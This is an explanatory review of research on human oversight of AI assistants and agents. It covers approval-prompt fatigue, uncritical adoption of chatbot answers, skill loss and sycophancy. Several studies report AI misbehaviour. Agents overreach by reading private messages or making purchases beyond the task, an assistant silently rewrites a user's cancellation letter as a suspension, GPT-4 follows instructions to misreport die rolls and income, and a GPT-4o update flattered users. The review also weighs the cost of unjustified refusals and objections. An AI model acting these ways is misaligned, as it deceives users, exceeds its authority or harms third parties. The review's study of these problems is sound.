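Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested approval prompts with people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the participants had set, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or deny every action approved 40 per cent of the actions that went too far.

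Another 35 people wrote their own rules in advance. For spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information, they told the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it. This gave them an extra form of control, but the share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who approved each action (confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. When the agent asked, they approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that the agent carried out for them.

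The 67 per cent and the 40 per cent are not directly comparable, because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see its prompts. For private messages, 10 of the 35 people with rules had chosen "never", so the prompts went to a more permissive group. Even with those 10 included, the agent read the messages for 19 of the 35 people with rules (54 per cent), compared with 12 of the 34 without (35 per cent).

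Yan sees a gap between stating a preference and committing to it. Writing the rules may also have made people feel protected and so less careful, much as control over publication made students disclose more in the privacy experiments. Yan's experiment did not test this explanation. Yan also assigned some later recruits to the rules group without randomisation, and the experiment involved no real money or messages.

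Not every approval was a mistake. One of the seven actions was phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88 per cent allowed the call, and many of them may have been glad of the help. A user who reads about an extra action and agrees to it has authorised it, even if it wasn't part of the original task, so the worry is about people who agree without reading.

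Repetition probably makes this more common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which uses the company's own data to support a product change, reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of plans. Of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6 per cent stopped a planted dangerous command. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

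A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a user who rejects only those 10 approves 99 per cent, and one who approves everything without reading approves 100 per cent. To tell these users apart, researchers need to know which requests were harmful, for instance because they planted some themselves.

Independent research also links frequent prompts to careless approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of the 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had accepted the risk of turning off all prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a short setup script can look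 routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

This may help explain why people reject plans more often than individual commands. A plan describes what the agent will do, which users can compare with what they want. A command may be more dangerous, but users have to work out its effects themselves. More information doesn't necessarily help. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people new to agents try Operator and Manus on simple tasks. Most managed the tasks, but the agents overwhelmed them with communication and presumed their trust before establishing credibility.

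*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A developer with a deadline, for example, may hand over more work and check less of it without trusting the agent any more than before.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the supervisory role is part of the problem, because users have to oversee the agent while doing their own work. They apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. They also suggest that developers could make matters worse by treating users' approvals as evidence that the agent succeeded. Training could then favour plans that are easy to skim, and tired users would approve those even faster. This last step is a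 prediction, but training assistants on the answers people prefer can similarly teach them to flatter.

### Checking without catching the mistake

People can also keep checking an assistant's work and still miss important defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents and separately measured how well they thought they were overseeing the agents, what they did, and whether it worked. Participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially. Using the number of tests run or files opened to measure their effective control would therefore overstate it.

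Approval prompts are only one way people supervise agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. These developers also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. Any of these methods can give false reassurance. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

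Even an approval step for a single, readable letter can fail. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had 360 people play investors who first worked with an assistant on a letter recommending a startup. They later decided to withdraw their investment and asked for a letter cancelling it. The assistant wrote that letter for 60 people, but for another 60 it wrote one that only suspended the investment, without mentioning the change. Everyone could read the letter in full and then send it, ask for changes or hold it back.

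Of the 60 people who received the altered letter, 75 per cent sent it and only seven sent a cancellation. Although the assistant had replaced their decision, they hardly felt that it had questioned that decision. They rated this feeling at 2.57 out of 7, about the same as the 2.52 among people whose assistant had complied.

Some of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter may have read it and changed their minds. Afterwards, 34 of them said they wanted a suspension, but so did 43 per cent of the people whose assistant had complied. The clearest failures are the other 11, who sent the letter but said afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

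In three other groups, the assistant openly questioned the decision before writing anything. Only 47 to 60 per cent of these people sent a letter, compared with 88 per cent of those whose assistant complied, but every letter they sent was a cancellation. The assistant was less obedient at first, and its objections may have talked some people out of a decision they had already made. But the objections left users with a more accurate idea of what they were approving than the silent change did. The assistant's replies were scripted and the scenario was fictional, so people might read more carefully with their own $10,000 at stake.

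### How often an agent should ask

If people stop reading when an agent asks too often, the agent might do better to ask less. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Seven disliked checking the work only at the end, when an early mistake could have spoiled everything after it. But one participant also disliked checking every step, saying "I'd rather do it myself".

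Zhou and colleagues then built a model that schedules checks to save the user as much time as possible. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. The chance that ten steps in a row are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so a user who waits until the end will usually have to search all ten for a mistake. After five steps the chance is 59 per cent, and there is less to search and redo. For each possible time of the next check, the model adds up

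time to check + (chance of no error × time to finish) + (chance of an error × time to find it, fix it, redo the work and finish)

The second bracket covers every step where the first error could occur. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that give the lowest total. Frequent checks make sense when the agent is unreliable or when redoing work after a mistake takes a long time, and fewer when each check is slow.

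In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, 39 (81 per cent) preferred these intermediate checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.54 per cent less time. The test did not include an agent that asked at every step. The model also minimises time, not harm, and a quick step can still do harm, such as deleting the photographs.

More importantly, the model assumes that people who check always recognise whether the work is correct. In the researchers' first study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. The model also leaves out the possibility that people become less attentive with each prompt, in which case an extra check would make later ones less effective. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before the user reviews it, and requiring explicit verification before consequential actions. This would at least save people's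 attention for decisions that need it.

The effect of prompts on effective control depends on three things:

chance of stopping a harmful action = chance the agent asks about it × chance the user recognises the harm × chance that saying no works

An agent that asks for approval less often can leave its user with much more effective control, as an example with invented numbers shows. One agent asks about every action, and its user has answered so many prompts that they recognise only 5 per cent of harmful actions. If saying no works 90 per cent of the time, the chance of stopping a harmful action is 1 × 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 per cent. A second agent asks rarely and doesn't ask about 30 per cent of harmful actions, but its user is alert enough to recognise half of the harmful actions it does ask about. The chance is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 31.5 per cent. The second agent would lose this advantage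 if it rarely asked about the actions that mattered.

Every prompt gives people a visible chance to say no, so it can make them feel in control whether or not they use it well. Approving a harmful action feels the same as approving a safe one until the damage appears. More prompts can therefore raise perceived control while inattention lowers effective control, and an unread prompt protects the user little better than a placebo button. A tenant who has approved 40 routine emails, for example, may feel firmly in control while approving the cancellation of the standing order. People do sometimes sense the problem. In the group-chat experiment by Zhang and colleagues, they felt more in control of an agent that asked only about risky messages than of one that always asked.

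## What uncritical adoption costs and what reduces it

An approval prompt gives people at least one chance to check. A chatbot's answer usually comes without such a prompt, so a user can act on it without ever deciding whether to trust it. The harm this causes depends on what the answer was for, and it doesn't always fall on the user.

### Following wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. It contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keep thinking about the problem.

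They tested this with seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o whenever they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

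| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| People working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to be wrong | 31.5% |

People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77 per cent against 65), although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 80 per cent figure overstates the damage. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many who "followed" a wrong answer would have given it anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, and people consulted the chatbot on 52.8 per cent of them. If the advice had no effect on the other puzzles, people lost a correct answer in about 27 of every 100 consultations (14.3 / 52.8).

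The table also shows how accurate the chatbot had to be for people to gain from having it. If it is right with probability *p*, they break even when

0.710*p* + 0.315(1 − *p*) = 0.458

which gives a *p* of about 0.36. On these puzzles, people would have done better with a chatbot that was right only 40 per cent of the time than with none, provided they used it in the same way. That says more about how hard the puzzles are than about the merits of bad chatbots. But it does mean that uncritical adoption is mainly a problem where people would have done well by themselves, or where a single mistake is very expensive.

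The experiment supports the last step of the hypothesis, that trust leads to less checking. People whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. But Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, so people may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. The chatbot also never refused or objected, so the experiment can't show whether compliance contributed to that trust.

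Having an answer available may also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this even when the advice was wrong and people earned money for accuracy. The researchers made the AI give wrong advice almost every time. They leave open whether a mostly reliable AI would have as large an effect, and whether people trusted the AI or just found it easier to commit to an answer once they had one.

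### Distorted beliefs and borrowed decisions

Puzzles have correct answers, but many people ask assistants about their relationships, their health or what to do next. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They used Claude models to screen the conversations and rate them as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

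| Kind | What could happen | Severe example | Moderate or severe conversations analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 7,200 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 7,883 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions that depend on their values | The AI decides for the user in many areas of life | 13,172 |

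The totals in the last column are between about 0.5 and 0.9 per cent of the sample. Severe cases were much rarer. The most common, severe reality distortion, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues consider conservative for a large chatbot, that rate would mean 76,000 severe cases a day.

The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with under 1 per cent of conversations about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

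Users had mostly asked for the responses they got. In the reality distortion cases, the AI usually validated what the user already suspected, and the user then built on its reply. It seldom made things up. In the action distortion cases, people asked what to say to a partner or an employer, and the AI wrote complete messages, sometimes with instructions on when to send them. This is compliance in the strict sense of doing what the user asks, which an assistant can do without flattery.

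Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of harm. They found that users had adopted or acted on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720) and seemed to regret their actions in 0.018 per cent (about 270). Some people had sent a relative or former partner a message the AI had drafted and regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to come back and tell the chatbot.

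The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had already acted against their own values or judgement, but they stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. People apparently approve of such help until they notice the harm, and they may never notice that a belief is false.

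These ratings don't prove that people prefer disempowering answers, because nobody compared two replies to the same message. People who seek validation may also rate any reply highly. "Potential" is also a broad category. A tenant who keeps asking what to do about the landlord and sends each draft unchanged could count as a moderate case, even if every letter says exactly what the tenant means.

The severity ratings are also rough. More than 95 per cent of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a program that always answered "mild" would pass this test for every conversation except the severe ones. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, so they were studying their own company's product with its own models. The team published its prompts, so other companies could repeat the analysis.

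### When other people pay

A user can be entirely satisfied with an assistant, and right to be, while somebody else bears the cost. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a game in which people watch a die roll, report the number and earn more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent reported honestly when they did it themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

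- About 75 per cent were honest when they had to specify which number the machine should report for each roll.
- About 50 per cent were honest when they chose examples for the machine to learn from.
- About 15 per cent were honest when they only set a goal, somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

People cheated most when they didn't have to spell out the cheating. Those with the least exact control over the reports also had the best excuse for them, which contradicts, or at least complicates, the idea that more control is always better for the user's conscience.

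In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI. Köbis and colleagues then gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, who earned a bonus for doing as they were told. Nearly all of the humans and machines followed honest instructions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, lists how many complied when the instructions called for cheating as much as possible:

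| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Reporting income for a tax that went to the Red Cross | 26% | 61% |

Many of the human agents therefore gave up money rather than lie for a stranger. Replacing them with machines would more than double the amount of fully dishonest reporting, even if nobody asked for more of it. In the die game, people asked for about as much cheating from the AI as from humans. In the tax game they asked the AI for only slightly more, intending machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and humans 85.0 per cent.

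Informing users better wouldn't solve this problem, since these users knew what they were asking for. Köbis and colleagues instead tried adding messages to the AI's instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity had little effect on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and most of their replies still followed instructions to cheat at the die game. The most effective message forbade misreporting the rolls under any circumstances and came at the end of the user's request. But developers can hardly write such a ban for every possible fraud, and users who want to cheat won't add one.

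All four models are now old, and the stakes were small. A current assistant might refuse more often or be harder to stop. But the comparison with humans matters whatever the exact rates, because an accountant told to hide income may refuse out of conscience, and an employer who gives the job to a compliant assistant avoids that obstacle.

### Skills that fade or never form

People who let an assistant do the work may become worse at doing it themselves, which would also make them worse at noticing the assistant's mistakes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) link this loss of skill to assistants' compliance. They argue that a good mentor sometimes declines to help so that a student will learn, whereas AI assistants give instant, complete answers and rarely refuse except for safety reasons.

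In their second experiment, people solved three easy fraction problems and then eleven harder ones. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three final problems. Among the 585 people analysed, those who had been given the AI solved 71 per cent of these problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked without it. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems (10 against 7 per cent), but this difference could easily be chance.

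The first experiment found larger effects. The AI group solved 57 per cent of the problems and skipped 20 per cent, while the group without AI solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. But the comparison was less fair, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people with the AI could pass that test without knowing any fractions. The smaller gap in the second experiment is therefore the better estimate.

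How people used the AI seems to have affected their results. The 61 per cent who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it solved 89 per cent, far more than the group without AI. This suggests that more able or more motivated people were less inclined to ask for answers, so some of the apparent harm from asking may come from differences between the people who asked and those who didn't.

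Fifteen minutes is too short to lose the ability to subtract fractions, so the people with AI had just practised less, and perhaps also lost the will to struggle once the help was gone. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied something closer to learning at work by having software developers complete a task with a programming library that was new to them. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that all 52 participants could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent.

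Anthropic, where the research took place, reports that the AI saved people only about two minutes, which was not statistically significant. The largest gap in the quiz was on debugging, or finding out why code fails. Developers need this skill to supervise a coding agent, so a person who learns a library by delegating may end up approving code they can't judge.

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 19 experienced doctors there began using software that flags possible precancerous growths during a colonoscopy. In the three months before, they found at least one such growth in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 per cent). In the three months after, the figure was 145 of the 648 procedures they did without the software (22.4 per cent). The review found no other direct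 evidence of this kind in medicine.

The six-point fall in the Polish study's detection rate could mean that doctors overlooked growths in dozens of patients, or, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out, that the patients were different. The two groups differed in ways that affect how often doctors find growths, and neither the number of growths found per procedure nor the detection of advanced ones fell significantly. Both figures should probably have fallen too if the doctors had become worse at looking. The study is a reason to run a randomised trial rather than evidence that AI has already made specialists less competent.

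Not all of the evidence shows a loss of skill. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, mentions field research suggesting that inexperienced employees kept what they had learned with an AI's help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment that found no later loss of skill, and cautions that even the randomised trials don't establish a lasting loss.

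Losing some skills doesn't matter much. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. A tenant who never learns to write a formal letter may not miss the skill, but never learning to tell sound legal advice from bad is more serious, because that skill protects the tenant when the assistant is wrong.

How well people perform with an assistant is also a poor guide to what they can do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after they had access to AI. Predictions based on people's performance with the AI overestimated how well they would do alone. If people judge themselves in the same way, some of the perceived agency gains that Beacock and colleagues describe would disappear when people lost access to the assistant.

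### How liking becomes training

If users like assistants that comply and agree, developers can end up building more of that behaviour into them without intending to. The usual route is a *preference model*. Developers show people two answers to the same request, record which one they prefer, and fit a program that gives each answer a score *r* such that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns a difference between scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 1 gives about 73 per cent. The developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

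Suppose answer A gives the tenant a letter at once, answer B gives the same letter after a warning about eviction, and people prefer A 55 per cent of the time. A then scores higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. An assistant that always gave the higher-scoring answer would never include the warning, even though 45 per cent of people wanted it.

Training isn't usually that extreme, because developers also penalise the assistant for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. With a common form of this penalty, the best the assistant can do is to follow the rule

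odds of A after training = odds of A before × e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If A and B were equally likely before and β is 0.1, the odds of A become e², or about 7.4 to 1. The assistant now omits the warning 88 per cent of the time. With a β of 0.05 it does so 98 per cent of the time.

Training has turned a slight preference among the raters into a steady habit in the model, and a modest gain in quality doesn't reverse it. If some raters notice that the warning is useful, the difference in score might fall to 0.1, and only 52.5 per cent would prefer the letter without it. With a β of 0.1, the trained model would still leave out the warning 73 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but the formula produces this amplification whenever β is well below 1.

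Preference models don't have to reward compliance. Several of the reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested ranked a direct refusal first when the user meant harm. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to choose the best answer from increasingly large sets. If the model favoured disempowering replies, they should have become more common as the sets grew. The rate hardly changed, so the model neither amplified the problem nor corrected it.

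In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Together, it said, these changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

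Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off before the update was released. But the automated test results looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy among those it used to approve releases. It released the update based on the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial failed to catch the problem because it was based on what users liked, which isn't surprising given how users rated the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied.

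OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 versions, tells models not to flatter users, agree with them all the time, or change the facts to suit how someone phrases a question. *Claude's Constitution* also rules out flattery, and accepts reliance on Claude only where the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who wants a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude needn't insist on teaching them.

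The documents also agree that, in a case like the tenant's, the model should briefly mention a concern and then respect the user's decision, which is roughly what the tenant's second assistant did. But these are statements of intent, and the figures from Cheng and colleagues and from Sharma and colleagues are based on 2025 data, so those figures don't show how well the models of late 2026 follow the documents.

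### Making people think first

One way to reduce overreliance is to change how people use the assistant, without changing the assistant itself. Shaw and Nave tried this in their third experiment, with 450 people. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When these participants consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the other half, and followed slightly more of its right ones.

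| Puzzles solved | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People with payment and feedback solved more puzzles of every kind, including those they did alone. When the chatbot was wrong, they still did 19 points worse than when working alone, compared with 12 points worse for the others. That difference may be chance, since each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot. Payment and feedback made people think harder, but there is no sign that they made the chatbot's mistakes less harmful. Outside a laboratory, few people learn within seconds whether the advice they took was right.

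Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with a simulated AI's help. People had to request the AI's suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait for it to appear. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did.

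But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A company that chose a design based on users' preferences would therefore tend to pick the one that leaves users most exposed to errors. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, although the second group presumably needs the help more.

With language models, the clearest result comes from teaching. Tsipursky describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students, who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with an AI tutor that encouraged them to work on the problem instead of supplying the solution, or with no AI:

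| | Practice score compared with no AI | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No such harm |

The tutor acted as a forcing function because students couldn't get the answer just by asking. It avoided most of the damage and helped more during practice, so a less compliant assistant isn't necessarily less useful. However, the very large gain in practice didn't carry over to the exam to nearly the same extent, and a student who has chosen to practise is more willing to put up with hints than an employee who needs a figure quickly.

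Raising the price of help also reduced how often people requested it in the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues. People who requested help did worse once it was no longer available, and those who put more effort into solving puzzles on their own improved more. The researchers randomised the price but not the effort, so it is too early to conclude that charging people makes them learn.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that employers train the people who supervise agents to recognise their own fatigue, rotate them before their attention fails, and keep them in practice at the underlying work. They present these measures as lessons from older research on automation and haven't tested them with agents.

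Warnings are much easier to add, which may be why nearly every chatbot carries one. Mitchell and colleagues complain that a line telling users to check important information doesn't give them the means to do it. There is also little reason to expect much from a general warning, because Cheng and colleagues found that a reply swayed people just as much when they believed an AI had written it. A warning about a particular claim ("this depends on where you live, so check with a housing charity") gives the tenant something to act on. According to the research on "I don't know" answers, it is still unclear whether teaching people how language models fail would work better.

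### Making the assistant push back

The alternative is to have the assistant challenge its user. A few lines of instructions can change its manner considerably. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares a standard assistant with two others. One is direct and is told to skip unnecessary praise. The other is "soft-sycophantic" and is told to lead with agreement and to treat any pushback from the user as a strong signal to revise its position. The last instruction shows how a gentle manner can do harm. Raising a concern tentatively is harmless, but an assistant that gives way whenever its user objects is useless as a check on that user.

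Experiments by Hall and Hart and by Cheng and colleagues showed that people like an assistant less when it challenges them, though acknowledging the user's view first might reduce this effect. What helps people therefore conflicts with what they like, whether the friction comes from the interface or from the assistant.

This conflict is not inevitable, however, and is strongest when researchers ask people right after a conversation, before they know how the advice turned out. People gave low ratings to conversations in which they already regretted a message, which suggests that opinions change once people see the consequences. A developer could ask users a week later whether they were glad they had sent the message, and train on those answers. This would be slower and more expensive than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it would miss everyone who never found out that they had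 been misled.

### The case for ready compliance

All of these remedies assume that someone other than the user should decide how much the user should think. A serious objection is that adults are entitled to run their own affairs, including by taking advice without examining it and making choices that others consider foolish. Nobody expects a word processor, for example, to check whether a resignation letter is wise.

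Sharma and colleagues accept much of this, despite the alarming conversations they found. They write that deference is not in itself a problem, since people reasonably defer to doctors, for example. They also hold that an AI that replaces its user's values with its own risks disempowering that person, however good its intentions. By this standard, an assistant that talks a tenant out of a justified protest has done harm, even if the tenant is grateful for the advice.

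Uncritical adoption can also be sensible. Shaw and Nave note that surrender "is not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system statistically better than oneself may be the best policy. Checking takes time, and a person who verifies every answer from an assistant that is right 99 times in 100 will spend most of that time confirming correct answers.

Then there is the matter of who is right. An assistant that objects can be mistaken, and when most requests are fine, most of its objections may be. Suppose that 5 of every 100 requests rest on a real mistake by the user. The assistant notices 80 per cent of these mistakes, but it also objects to 10 per cent of the sound requests:

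justified objections: 5 × 0.8 = 4

unjustified objections: 95 × 0.1 = 9.5

Only 4 of the 13.5 objections, or 30 per cent, are justified. It is therefore reasonable for users to learn to dismiss objections, but they will then dismiss the justified ones too, much as people stop reading approval prompts. If the assistant objected to only 1 per cent of sound requests, there would be 4 justified objections for every 0.95 unjustified ones, so about 81 per cent would be justified. An assistant that can't come close to that rate on a given subject should perhaps not raise objections there unless a mistake would have serious consequences.

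This argument is strongest against refusals. An unjustified refusal leaves the user without help, while an unjustified objection delays them by a few seconds. If the tenant's assistant warns about eviction and the tenant has already taken legal advice, the tenant confirms and gets the letter. If the tenant didn't know about the risk, the warning may save their home. Such warnings are worthwhile even with two or three false alarms for each real one, provided the assistant raises the point once and then does what the user asks.

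Respect for autonomy is also a weak reason for an assistant to withhold relevant facts. People exercise autonomy by choosing between options they understand, and a tenant who doesn't know about the risk of eviction hasn't chosen to take it. In Yang's experiment, the assistant that openly questioned an investor's decision left people better informed about what they were sending than the one that quietly altered the letter. An assistant that complies but omits a relevant fact falls somewhere between the two.

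The argument no longer holds when compliance harms others. The person who told GPT-4 to misreport income exercised autonomy at the expense of the Red Cross, and respect for that person's choices is no reason to comply. The case for compliance is even weaker when a user is in an acute crisis, where Sharma and colleagues think immediate safety should come before empowerment. For the many other requests that mainly affect the person asking and that the person understands, an assistant that simply does the work is probably better, and its users are right to like it.
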